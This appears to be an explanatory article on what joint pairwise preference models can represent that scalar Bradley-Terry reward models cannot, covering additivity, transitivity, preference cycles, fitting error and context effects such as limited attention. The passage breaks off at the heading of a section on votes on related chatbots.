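# What joint pairwise preference models can represent that scalar reward models cannot

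## How do scalar reward models and joint pairwise models judge two answers?

A preference model is a machine-learning model that predicts which of two answers to a prompt people will prefer. Developers use preference models to train large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and to choose among their outputs. Two designs are common. A scalar reward model reads the prompt and one answer and outputs a single number, the reward. To compare two answers, developers run the model on each and subtract one reward from the other. A joint pairwise model reads the prompt and both answers together and outputs the probability that people prefer the first. The joint design can represent some patterns of preference that no assignment of rewards can reproduce, but it takes more computation to run.

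### Preference data

Both kinds of model learn from records that contain a prompt (such as a request to summarize a news story), two answers, and a label for the better answer. The labels come from paid annotators, experts, other AI models or automatic checkers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the usual reason for collecting comparisons instead of scores, which is that people find comparisons easier and make them more reliably. Someone who cannot say whether a summary deserves six or seven out of ten can often say which of two is better. Some projects collect rankings and break them into pairs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes how the makers of InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, had people rank four to nine answers per prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs.

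*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against treating preference labels as ground truth, because people make these judgments under time pressure and in a cultural context, and two reasonable annotators may disagree. Preference models therefore predict a probability, which one can read as the chance that a randomly chosen person would prefer the first answer.

Developers want a model that predicts these labels because reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses far more answers than annotators could read. In RLHF, a language model writes answers, a preference model evaluates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The preference model can also pick the best of several candidate answers, with no further training of the language model.

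### The scalar reward model

Lambert describes the standard way to build a scalar reward model, which is to add one small layer to an existing language model. A language model normally computes probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word). The added layer instead turns the model's internal state at the last token of the answer into a single number, r.

A rule then has to convert two rewards into a probability. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 and which closely resembles the Elo system for rating chess players:

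$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here A ≻ B means that a person prefers A to B, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose answer A has a reward of 1.2 and answer B a reward of 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is about 0.69, so the model predicts that 69% of people prefer A. Rewards of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same prediction because it depends only on the difference, so a reward has no fixed meaning on its own.

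Training looks for rewards that make the recorded labels probable. For each pair it computes a loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected})\big)$$

The loss is about 0.37 if the annotator chose A in the example and about 1.17 if the annotator chose B. In the second case, the next update changes the rewards more, raising B's and lowering A's. This is logistic regression on reward differences. It doesn't need a correct reward for any answer, since the pairs alone determine the gaps. Lambert calls the Bradley-Terry form a useful approximation of human preferences, and *From Approximation to Emergence* adds that using it does not require believing that human values literally lie on a single scale.

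### The joint pairwise model

*LLM-Blender* (Jiang, Ren and Lin, 2023) introduced PairRanker, an early joint model for chatbot answers, to pick the best of eleven language models' answers to the same instruction. PairRanker combines the prompt, the first answer and the second answer into one input, with special markers between the parts. The network's attention layers can then relate any word of one answer to any word of the other. A small classification head on top produces a number for each answer, and the difference between the two numbers represents the model's confidence that the first answer is better.

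Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, dispensed with a special head and put the comparison to a language model as a question. Their template for summaries, slightly reworded, was:

> You are an expert at rating summaries. Read the text and the two summaries below, and output 1 or 2 for the better one.
> Text: [the text]
> Summary 1: [first summary]
> Summary 2: [second summary]
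> Better summary:

The language model computes a raw score for every token it could write next. Munos and colleagues took the score of one fixed token, passed it through σ, and treated the result as the probability that the first summary is better. They then adjusted the model on 92,820 human comparisons with the cross-entropy loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected} \mid \text{prompt})$$

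They also trained a scalar reward model on the same data. Its loss has the same form as the joint model's, since both penalise a low probability for the recorded label. However, the scalar model must compute that probability from two scores, one computed separately for each answer, while the joint model can use anything in the two texts.

More recent joint models write out an analysis before judging the answers. The reward model in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a report on an open language model from NVIDIA, takes a conversation and two candidate answers as input. It discusses the strengths and weaknesses of each answer, then gives each a helpfulness score and ranks the two. Its output is text rather than a probability, but it still reads both answers together.

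### Training on pairs and reading pairs

A Bradley-Terry reward model is a scalar model even though it learns from pairs. It reads one answer at a time, in both training and use, and its loss compares the two answers only by subtracting their scores. *PaTaRM* (Jian, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) notes that a scalar model trained on comparisons can evaluate a single answer, whereas many pairwise generative models need a second answer before they can output anything. Jiang and colleagues made the same observation about older systems for ranking summaries, which were trained to contrast good candidates with bad ones but, once trained, scored each candidate alone.

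PairRanker and the Nemotron model are joint pairwise models, even though they output a number for each answer. They compute the number for A from an input that includes B, so it may change when C replaces B. A scalar reward for A stays the same regardless of which answer A is compared with.

### Log-odds, additivity, transitivity, cycles and context

Comparing the two designs takes five terms. A café can supply the examples for most of them.

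If three in four customers prefer coffee to tea, the odds for coffee are 3 to 1, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.10. An even split has log-odds of 0, and a majority for tea makes them negative. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of A over B equal the reward of A minus the reward of B, which was 0.8 in the earlier example. A joint model's probability converts to log-odds in the same way, so the two designs can be compared on one scale.

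Log-odds are additive when those of A over C equal those of A over B plus those of B over C, just as differences in height add up. If café customers prefer coffee to tea by 3 to 1 and tea to cocoa by 2 to 1, additivity fixes the odds of coffee over cocoa at 6 to 1, a probability of about 86%. A scalar reward model with the Bradley-Terry rule always has this property, because the reward for tea cancels out of the sum.

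Transitivity is a weaker condition than additivity. It requires only that if most customers prefer coffee to tea and most prefer tea to cocoa, then most prefer coffee to cocoa, by any margin. If only 60% prefer coffee to cocoa, that is enough for transitivity but too few for additivity.

Transitivity fails in a cycle, where A usually wins against B, B against C, and C against A, as in rock, paper, scissors. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples. The way people collect data matters, because an annotator who ranks nine answers cannot record a cycle among them, even if judging each pair separately would have produced one.

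Context dependence means that what counts for or against an answer depends on the answer it is compared with. Someone choosing between two flats at the same rent may choose the one with a balcony, but if the other flat were half the rent, the balcony would hardly matter. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026), a study of votes on chatbot answers, cites a similar 2020 model by Bower and Balzano, in which people compare two items on the features that differ between them. Context dependence can change how strongly people prefer one option to another without changing the order of the options, so it need not produce a cycle.

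### What a joint reading costs

To compare K answers, a scalar model scores each answer once, and every comparison is then a subtraction of two scores. A joint model has to run once for each pair, or K(K−1)/2 times in all, with both answers in the input. Many users run every pair in both orders, which doubles the count.

| Answers | Scalar readings | Joint readings, each pair once | Joint readings, both orders | One fixed opponent, both orders |
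|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| 11 | 11 | 55 | 110 | 20 |
| 16 | 16 | 120 | 240 | 30 |

The last column is a shortcut from *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), which chooses one answer at random as a pivot and compares all the others with it. Jiang and colleagues offered another, which compares the current best answer with each remaining candidate in turn and finds a winner in K−1 comparisons. Both skip most of the pairs. When preferences form a cycle, the winner under the second shortcut depends on the order in which the candidates are compared.

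*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) calls the computation for joint pairwise models prohibitive because it grows quadratically with the number of answers. That seems too strong for small groups, since the training recipe in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) runs a joint model on every pair of sampled answers to each prompt. The objection is hard to dismiss for hundreds of candidates, and it is one reason for using embedding preference models, which process each answer separately but output a vector instead of a single number.

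The other drawback of joint models is sensitivity to order. A scalar model scores each answer separately, so order cannot affect its scores. A joint model reads both answers in one input and processes each position differently, so swapping the answers can reverse its verdict. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that one joint model, RRM-7B, scored 75.8 on a test of instruction-following with the answers in one order and 29.6 after a change of order. In *FormalRewardBench* (2026), which tests whether models can tell correct mathematical proofs from incorrect ones, Claude Opus 4.5 was right 85.0% of the time when the correct proof came first and 69.7% when it came second. For DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B the figures were 94.9% and 9.8%, but that model specialises in writing proofs, so its result is weak evidence about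 models trained to compare answers.

Reversals caused by swapping the order of the answers are errors rather than context dependence, since the competing answer is the same in both runs. Developers reduce them by shuffling the order during training, or by including each training example in both orders, as NVIDIA's team did. Zhang and colleagues find that the output of models trained with shuffling remains highly asymmetric. It is more reliable to run the model in both orders and average the log-odds, reversing the sign for the swapped run. This makes the probabilities of A over B and of B over A sum to one, but it doubles the compute needed for each comparison.

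Advocates of joint models claim three gains in return. First, how the model judges an answer can depend on the competing answer, as with the flats. Second, the model can pick up small differences by comparing the texts directly. This was the main motive of Jiang and colleagues, who expected good language models to produce answers of nearly equal quality. Third, the model can represent cycles, which Munos and colleagues stress because a population can have cyclic preferences even if no single member does. The second gain concerns learning rather than representation. A scalar model can represent a small difference as a small gap between two rewards, and the dispute is over whether it learns the right gap when it never processes the answers together.

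## What does giving each answer a single score rule out?

Errors in a scalar reward model's estimate of the gap between two answers can come from too little training, and more training may correct them. Other errors come from subtracting one reward from another, and no amount of training would remove them. For a fixed prompt and set of answers, algebra shows which patterns of preference the subtraction rules out.

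### Free numbers

Suppose a survey measured, for every pair among n answers to one prompt, what share of people prefer one to the other. The resulting table has n(n−1)/2 entries, each of which can in principle vary independently of the rest. A scalar reward model has to reproduce the table from n rewards, and because its predictions depend only on the differences between rewards, it has only n−1 free parameters. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces that model's limits to this count.

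| Answers | Free numbers in the scores | Free numbers in the table | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 10 | 9 | 45 | 36 |
| 16 | 15 | 120 | 105 |

A joint pairwise model can in principle match every entry, but its extra freedom makes unjudged pairs harder to predict. If preferences are close to additive, a scalar model can use nine well-chosen comparisons among ten answers to predict the other 36. Without that assumption, each of the 45 entries needs its own evidence, or a network good enough to infer it from the texts.

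### The cycle-sum condition

Let ℓ(A, B) stand for the log-odds of A over B. Swapping the answers reverses the sign, so ℓ(B, A) = −ℓ(A, B). Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, proves that rewards can reproduce a table exactly if and only if the log-odds add up to zero around every closed loop of comparisons. For three answers the condition is

$$\ell(A,B) + \ell(B,C) + \ell(C,A) = 0$$

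One half of the proof uses the cancellation that makes Bradley-Terry log-odds additive. If exact rewards exist, the log-odds of preferring one answer to another is the difference between their rewards. Summing the log-odds around a loop of answers adds and subtracts each reward once, so the total is zero for a loop of any length.

For the other half, suppose that every loop adds up to zero. Pick any answer as a reference, call it R, and set its reward to 0. Give every other answer a reward equal to its log-odds over R. Now take any two other answers, A and B. The loop from A to B to R and back gives ℓ(A, B) + ℓ(B, R) + ℓ(R, A) = 0, which rearranges to

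$$\ell(A,B) = \ell(A,R) - \ell(B,R) = r(A) - r(B)$$

So these rewards reproduce the log-odds of every pair. Choosing a different reference would only shift all the rewards by the same amount.

This argument uses only the triangles that include R. There are (n−1)(n−2)/2 of them, which equals the shortfall in the table above. Each triangle gives one equation that a scalar model must satisfy, even if people's preferences don't.

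Checking triangles is enough only when the table is complete. When some pairs have not been compared, Xing's proof replaces the direct log-odds over R with a sum along a path of comparisons that leads to R. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) gives an example with six items in which every available triangle adds up to zero but the loop through all six does not.

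Currency exchange is a useful analogy. Every currency can have a single price exactly when no trader can profit by exchanging money through a series of currencies and back into the first. Rewards correspond to the logarithms of those prices.

The condition is much older than reward models. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, find it in work from 1955 and, in another form, from 1965:

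$$P(A \succ B)\,P(B \succ C)\,P(C \succ A) = P(A \succ C)\,P(C \succ B)\,P(B \succ A)$$

Suppose three people each judge a different one of the three pairs. The left side is the probability that their verdicts form a cycle in one direction, and the right side is the probability that they form one in the other. With the café's additive odds for coffee, tea and cocoa, both sides equal 1/14, so one in seven sets of three verdicts would be circular by chance. A few circular labels in a dataset are therefore no evidence against a scalar model, but one direction turning up more often than the other would be.

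The way developers build a dataset can also make the condition hold. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show that the Bradley-Terry model fits exactly if the chosen answers come from one source and the rejected answers come independently from another. An answer's reward is then the logarithm of how many times more likely the first source is to produce it than the second. Developers create such data when they pair a strong model's answers with a weak model's and always label the strong model's answer as better. A scalar model fits this data well because of how the developers made the pairs, so we can learn little from the fit about whether human preferences are additive.

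### Additive, transitive and cyclic tables

Three small tables show how far preferences can depart from the Bradley-Terry model. In each, two thirds of people prefer A to B and two thirds prefer B to C. The tables differ only in the share of people who prefer A to C.

| Type of table | A over B | B over C | A over C | Log-odds around the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 67% | 67% | 80% | 0 |
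| Transitive but not additive | 67% | 67% | 60% | 0.98 |
| Cyclic | 67% | 67% | 33% | 2.08 |

Statisticians grade transitivity by how large a share of people must prefer A to C when at least half prefer A to B and at least half prefer B to C. Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026) give the usual definitions in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*. Strong stochastic transitivity requires the share preferring A to C to be at least as large as the larger of the other two shares. Moderate stochastic transitivity requires it to be at least as large as the smaller of the two. Weak stochastic transitivity requires it to be at least one half, the minimum for an overall ranking. The additive table meets all three requirements, the table with 60% meets only the weak one, and the cyclic table meets none.

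Fang and colleagues explain that strong transitivity holds for any rule that turns the difference between two scores into a probability that rises with the difference. Replacing σ with another such curve, such as the normal curve in Thurstone's older model, therefore cannot produce the 60% table. Additivity is stricter. A table with 67%, 67% and 75% satisfies strong transitivity, but under the Bradley-Terry model the first two values require the third to be 80%.

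A scalar model can still rank the answers in the 60% table correctly. If the three pairs are equally common in the data, Bradley-Terry training gives rewards of about 0.37 for A, 0 for B and −0.37 for C, so the majority's favorite has the higher reward in every pair. But the model predicts preferences of 59% for A over B, 59% for B over C and 68% for A over C, which makes A against C the most one-sided comparison when it is actually the closest. No rewards that keep this order can avoid the error, because the reward gap between A and C is the sum of the other two gaps.

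The cyclic table is the only one whose majorities no scalar ranking can match, because A would need a higher reward than B, B a higher reward than C, and C a higher reward than A. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove more generally that when no pair is tied, rewards can be assigned to agree with every majority if and only if the majorities contain no cycle.

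If the preferences contain no cycles, we can always assign rewards that match them. We can start from any answer and keep moving to one that beats the current answer. Without a cycle, we never return to an earlier answer, so we must end at one that nothing beats. We give that answer the highest reward, remove it, and repeat with the rest.

Liu and colleagues also show that checking for cycles of three is enough to detect any cycle. For example, suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If A beats C, then A, C and D form one.

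Scalar rewards cannot represent a cycle of preferences because a higher reward must mean a better answer. Without that requirement, one number per item would be enough. For example, we could number rock, paper and scissors 0, 1 and 2, and say that each loses to the next and 2 loses to 0. But these numbers would only be labels, so it would be pointless to train a language model to make them larger.

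Games offer plenty of data on the middle case. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, examined more than 4.7 million online chess games between strong players and more than 1.7 million games of StarCraft II, a strategy video game. They gave each player two numbers instead of one, in a model that can represent either a ranking or a cycle. When they kept only pairs of chess players who had met more than 80 times, the fitted model was fully transitive. The model fitted to StarCraft II was less transitive, even for pairs who had played more than 200 games.

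On a separate collection of games played by computer programs, their model usually predicted unseen match-ups better than Elo ratings did. The improvement was greatest in games that experts regard as cyclic, and using more parameters did not help in Connect Four. So the evidence that additivity fails is stronger than the evidence that it fails by a large amount in games with a clear ranking.

### What training finds when no exact scores exist

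Bradley-Terry training settles on a set of rewards even when no rewards fit exactly. Pukdee and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, these are the rewards whose predictions come closest to the true table. They measure closeness by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which for one pair with true probability p and predicted probability q is

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = p\log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

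The divergence is the average extra loss from predicting q when the true probability is p, and it is zero only when q equals p. Training minimises the average divergence over all pairs, weighted by how often each pair occurs in the data. More labels bring the rewards closer to this best approximation, but it still differs from the true table of preference probabilities.

Hamilton and colleagues note that in a fitted Bradley-Terry model, each item's expected number of wins equals its actual number. If every pair is compared equally often, the model therefore ranks answers by their average win rate against the others. An answer can then gain rank by winning one comparison by a large margin, even if it narrowly loses another.

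A third description applies when all the log-odds are small. The curve σ is then nearly a straight line, and Xing shows that the fit is approximately a weighted least-squares projection. It minimises

$$\sum_{\text{pairs}} w_{ij}\,\big(\ell(i,j) - (r(i) - r(j))\big)^2$$

where the weight w is the share of the data that concerns that pair. Jiang, Lim and colleagues had already proposed this method for ranking. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) uses an equally weighted version to define the score of a language model, so that the score has a clear meaning whether or not the Bradley-Terry model holds.

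### How a fit can reverse a ranking

Xing gives an example in which the approximation puts the wrong answer first. Suppose the log-odds are e for A over B, e for A over C, and 5e for B over C, where e is a small positive number. A wins both its comparisons, and there is no cycle. But the log-odds around the loop add to e + 5e − e = 5e instead of zero, so no rewards fit exactly.

Suppose that the three pairs are equally common, and set C's reward to 0. Writing a and b for the rewards of A and B, the least-squares fit minimises

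$$(e - (a-b))^2 + (e - a)^2 + (5e - b)^2$$

Setting the derivatives with respect to a and b to zero gives 2a − b = 2e and 2b − a = 4e, so a = 8e/3 and b = 10e/3. The model ranks B above A, although most people prefer A to B.

We can check this quickly because, with a complete table and equal weights, an answer's least-squares score is the sum of its log-odds against the others, divided by n. For A this is (e + e)/3 = 2e/3, for B it is (−e + 5e)/3 = 4e/3, and for C it is −2e. Adding 2e to each again gives 8e/3, 10e/3 and 0. B scores higher than A because its log-odds against C are so large.

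The result holds even when e is not tiny. With e = 0.4, solving the Bradley-Terry equations exactly gives rewards of about 0.98 for A and 1.11 for B. These are lower than the least-squares values of 1.07 and 1.33, but B still scores higher than A.

| Comparison | True log-odds | Least-squares fit | Remainder | True probability, e = 0.4 | Exact fit, e = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | e | −2e/3 | 5e/3 | 60% | 47% |
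| A over C | e | 8e/3 | −5e/3 | 60% | 73% |
| B over C | 5e | 10e/3 | 5e/3 | 88% | 75% |

Every fitted probability is wrong by about 13 percentage points. The model underestimates A's wins against B by as much as it overestimates A's wins against C, so A's expected total is still correct.

Bertrand and colleagues found the same reversal in Elo ratings. In their example, player 1 beats both of the others with the same probability, and player 2 beats player 3. If player 1 wins 55% of the time against each opponent and all pairs play equally often, player 2 gets the highest rating when they beat player 3 more than 65% of the time, because they then have the most expected wins.

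The ranking also depends on which comparisons the developers collect. In Xing's example, when e is small, A ranks first again if the pair A and B appears more than twice as often as each of the other pairs. The rewards rank the answers differently in the two datasets, even though people's preferences are the same.

Whether the reversal is a mistake depends on how the rewards are used. B has the higher average win rate, so someone who wants the answer that does best against a varied field might reasonably choose it. But a developer who uses the rewards to predict whether people prefer A or B will get that comparison wrong. In Xing's account, A is the better answer, and its margins are thin because people's attention is limited.

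Bertrand and colleagues' two numbers per player are enough to remove the problem. In the transitive form of their model, one number is the player's strength, u, and the other is a positive number they call consistency, v:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(v(A)\,v(B)\,(u(A) - u(B))\big)$$

The product of the two answers' consistencies sets the decisiveness of the comparison, which is how steeply the odds rise with the gap in strength. For e = 0.4, the model reproduces all three log-odds exactly if A, B and C have strengths of 2, 1 and 0 and consistencies of 0.2, 2 and 1. A is the strongest but wins narrowly because its consistency is low. The model can compute an answer's strength and consistency from that answer alone, so this failure of scalar rewards is not by itself a reason to read two answers together.

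### Score-like and cyclic parts

The least-squares fit and the remainder in the table above illustrate a general result. Jiang, Lim and colleagues show that any table of log-odds splits in exactly one way into a part that comes from scores and a part that runs around loops:

$$\ell(i,j) = \big(r(i) - r(j)\big) + c(i,j)$$

Each answer's weighted gains and losses cancel in the cyclic part c, so c does not affect any answer's score. With three answers and equal weights, c is one third of the loop sum on each pair, so every remainder in the example has size 5e/3. For n answers, Okahara and colleagues give the dimension of the cyclic part as (n−1)(n−2)/2, which equals both the shortfall and the number of triangle equations.

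The two parts are perpendicular, so their weighted squares add up to the weighted square of the whole table. This allows a simple measure of how far a table is from additive:

$$\text{cyclic share} = \frac{\sum w_{ij}\,c(i,j)^2}{\sum w_{ij}\,\ell(i,j)^2}$$

In the reversal example, the squared log-odds sum to 27e² and the squares of the cyclic part sum to 25e²/3, so the cyclic share is about 31%. The share is 0% for the additive table with 80%, about 28% for the transitive table with 60%, and 100% for the cyclic table with 33%.

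The name "cyclic share" is slightly misleading, because a table can have a large cyclic share without containing a cycle. The reversal example and the 60% table both have no cycles. The share also isn't enough to tell whether a scalar model gets the ranking wrong, since these two tables have nearly equal shares but the fit reverses a pair in only one of them. A measured share, such as the roughly 4% that Xing reports for one set of votes on chatbot answers, therefore doesn't bound the number of cycles or wrong rankings.

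How reliable a scalar ranking is also depends on where the preference cycles occur. Jiang, Lim and colleagues imagine gourmets who cannot agree on an order for hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, or for caviar, foie gras and truffles, but who nearly all prefer the second group to the first. The cyclic part of their preferences is then concentrated within the groups, so a scalar ranking would be unreliable for neighbouring items but still reliable for telling the two groups apart. For a reward model, this would mean trusting large gaps in reward more than small ones.

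Xing turns the cyclic part into a cost in prediction. For small log-odds, the lowest average KL divergence that any scalar model can reach is approximately

$$\text{information lost per comparison} \approx \frac{1}{8}\sum w_{ij}\,c(i,j)^2$$

with the weights adding up to one. The eighth comes from two factors. For two nearby predictions the divergence is about half of p(1−p) times the squared difference in log-odds, and p(1−p) is close to a quarter when the comparison is nearly even. The result is in nats, units of information worth about 1.44 bits each.

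In the reversal example, the formula gives a loss of 25e²/72, or 0.056 nats when e = 0.4. The divergence computed from the exact fit is 0.042 nats, so the formula overstates the loss by about a third, probably because the log-odds of B over C are 2 in that case, which is not small. Xing found the formula accurate to within about ten percent on the chatbot votes, where most comparisons were closer.

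Okahara and colleagues also caution that Bradley-Terry rewards need not match the score-like part of the decomposition exactly, because training on wins and losses minimises the KL divergence rather than the squared error. Collecting every pair equally often does not remove the difference. In the example with e = 0.4, B leads A by 0.27 in the score-like part but by only 0.12 in the exact fit.

### What a table of pairs leaves out

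A joint pairwise model can match any table of pairwise preferences, but the table may not determine which answer people choose when they are given three or more at once. The standard example is the red bus and blue bus problem, which Fang and colleagues mention as a paradox for score-based models.

Suppose half of commuters prefer driving to taking a red bus. A second company then starts running blue buses on the same route, identical except for color. Half of commuters still prefer driving to taking a blue bus, and commuters are evenly split between the two buses. With all three options available, about half will presumably drive and a quarter will take each bus.

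Now replace the buses with a train and a bicycle, and suppose that commuters are again evenly split on every pair. This time, a third of them might choose each option when all three are available. No model that takes in only two options at a time can distinguish this case from the previous one, because every pair is split 50–50 in both.

A scalar model can predict choices from a menu if one adds Luce's choice axiom, a 1959 principle that the odds between two options stay the same when other options are added. Hamilton and colleagues show that the axiom makes the probability of choosing an option proportional to the exponential of its score. In both transport examples, it gives each option a probability of one third, which is wrong for the buses. Luce expected problems with complex choices that people make in stages, such as deciding between car and bus and then between colors. A joint pairwise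 model needs some further rule to predict choices from a menu of three.

For ten answers, a scalar model has 9 free numbers and a table of pairs has 45, whereas a separate set of choice probabilities for every possible menu has 4,097. The menu can affect ordinary training data. When annotators rank several answers together, as they did for InstructGPT, two nearly identical drafts may influence how they judge a third. Splitting the ranking into pairs discards the information about which other answers were shown, so a joint model trained on those pairs can learn only the average effect of those other answers.

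## How can the verdict on an answer depend on the answer beside it?

Scores can fail to fit people's choices when some options are near-copies, even if people choose between only two options at a time. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) retells L. J. Savage's story of a child who cannot choose between a bicycle and a pony. A shopkeeper brings out a second bicycle, identical to the first except for a bell. The child immediately chooses it over the plain bicycle but still hesitates between it and the pony.

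Suppose the child picks the plain bicycle over the pony half the time, and the bicycle with the bell over the plain one 95% of the time. If preferences were additive, the child would then pick the bicycle with the bell over the pony 95% of the time, but the real figure is probably just over half. A scalar reward gives the bell one fixed value, which can't be both large enough to explain the choice between the two bicycles and small enough to explain the choice between a bicycle and the pony.

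Researchers have proposed several explanations for such patterns. Some of them leave the ranking of the options intact, while others can produce cycles.

### Comparing options on their differences

*Extending the Bounds of Rationality* (Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers, 2006) traces the example of the red and blue buses to one the economist Gerard Debreu gave in 1960, in which two recordings of the same Beethoven symphony compete with each other, which benefits a Debussy quartet.

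In 1972 the psychologist Amos Tversky proposed a mechanism called elimination by aspects. People pick one feature at random, with valuable features more likely to come up, and discard every option that lacks it. They repeat this until one option remains. A feature that both options have cannot eliminate either, so a choice between two depends only on what they don't share:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{v(A\text{ only})}{v(A\text{ only}) + v(B\text{ only})}$$

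Here v(A only) is the total value of the features that A has and B lacks. Suppose two drafts of an answer share features worth 8 points. The first draft has another 3 points of its own and the second has 1, for totals of 11 and 9. People prefer the first draft with probability 3/(3+1), or 75%. If the second draft is replaced by an answer that also totals 9 points but shares no features with the first, the probability falls to 11/(11+9), or 55%, although the gap in total value is the same.

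Tversky and Russo found this pattern in 1969 in a task with a correct answer. They showed prison inmates in Michigan pairs of rectangles and asked which was larger. The results that He and Natenzon report cover three of the rectangles, two with equal areas and one slightly larger. The inmates identified the larger one 85% of the time when the other had a similar shape, and 67% of the time when its shape was different. Differences in taste can't explain the gap, since the question was about area.

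Recent experiments on choices with several attributes support this. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) finds that people choose more consistently when two options differ a lot in value relative to how dissimilar they are. In choices between earlier and later payments, people contradicted themselves in about 5% of the problems where this ratio was highest and about four times as often where it was lowest. In an experiment where the researchers set each option's value, the pattern remained after they controlled for the difference in value.

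These findings matter for reward models because they conflict with strong stochastic transitivity, which any rule based on score differences must satisfy. Rieskamp and colleagues cite three older studies in which 25%, 26% and 46% of the triplets tested violated it. Chance presumably accounts for some of these violations, but Rieskamp and colleagues also describe a systematic pattern in which people give more weight to other attributes when two options are alike on one. If two jobs pay about the same, for example, the commute matters more.

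### Correlated errors

A second explanation goes back to work by the psychologist L. L. Thurstone in 1927. Suppose a judge's impression of each answer is the answer's score, s, plus a random error, and the judge picks the answer with the better impression. The errors partly cancel in the comparison if they are positively correlated, so they add less noise than independent errors would. For instance, a judge who dislikes bullet points will mark down two bulleted drafts by about the same amount, so the dislike barely affects the comparison between them.

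*Similar Models, Broken Odds* derives the size of this effect. Let every error have a normal distribution with variance τ², and let ρ be the correlation between the errors for A and B. The variance of the difference between the two errors is

$$\tau^2 + \tau^2 - 2\rho\tau^2 = 2\tau^2(1-\rho)$$

The judge prefers A when the score gap outweighs this difference, which happens with probability

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{s(A)-s(B)}{\tau\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}}\right)$$

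where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which has nearly the same shape as σ. A higher correlation makes the denominator smaller, so the same score gap produces a more one-sided result. If ρ₀ is the correlation for unrelated answers, the comparison of A with B is steeper than an unrelated comparison by the factor

$$k(A,B) = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho_0}{1-\rho}}$$

This factor is the decisiveness multiplier. A correlation of 0.5, against zero for unrelated answers, gives k ≈ 1.41. In terms of log-odds, the model becomes

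$$\ell(A,B) = k(A,B)\,\big(s(A)-s(B)\big)$$

The Bradley-Terry model is the special case in which k is the same for every pair. The model of chess and StarCraft players described earlier also let some comparisons be more decisive than others, but it computed each pair's multiplier from the two players' individual consistencies. Here the multiplier depends on how the two answers are related.

When votes from many judges are pooled, an error in the formula can be the difference between one judge's taste and the average taste, rather than a mistake. Votes alone therefore may not show whether each judge finds near-copies easier to compare or whether judges disagree less about them.

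### Limited attention

Xing offers a third explanation, in which some differences are harder to notice than others. In this account, the log-odds are

$$\ell(A,B) = \eta(A,B) + \beta(A,B)\,\big(R(A)-R(B)\big)$$

R is the reward a person would assign after considering everything relevant. The attention multiplier β is high when the difference between the two answers is easy to see and low when finding it takes work. The default η covers influences unrelated to quality, such as the order of the answers.

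Judges may split 50–50 on two summaries of a contract because the summaries are equally good, or because one misstates a clause that few judges check. Xing calls both comparisons hard, the first because the summaries are close in quality and the second because the error is hidden. In both cases, Bradley-Terry training gives the two summaries nearly equal rewards.

If attention is the same for every pair and there are no defaults, β only rescales the rewards and additivity holds. Uneven attention generally breaks additivity. Xing's reversal example, in which training ranks B above A, gives A, B and C rewards of 2, 1 and 0. The attention multipliers are e for A against B, 5e for B against C, and only e/2 for A against C, so judges mostly miss that A is far better than C.

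Xing also proves that votes cannot separate these quantities. Any set of rewards fits any table of votes if the defaults are free to vary. Even with no defaults, any rewards that agree with the majorities will fit, given suitable attention multipliers. More votes of the same kind don't help, so Xing recommends measuring something else, such as how long people take to decide.

In an earlier experiment, 25 people made 31,854 judgments about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The slope relating the true gap (how much closer one bar was than the other) to the log-odds of choosing correctly varied sixfold between people, from 0.45 to 2.70. A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about the signed gap, mostly about which bar was closer, but only 0.0001 bits about the gap's size. Response time carried 0.035 bits about the size, because people took 2.2 seconds on average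 when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds at the largest gap. However, judging bars is much simpler than judging chatbot answers, and the variation in slopes may reflect eyesight as well as attention.

Two of the three explanations, correlated errors and comparing options on their differences, predict unusually decisive votes between near-copies. The third, limited attention, predicts unusually indecisive votes if the differences are hard to spot.

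### Votes on related chatbots

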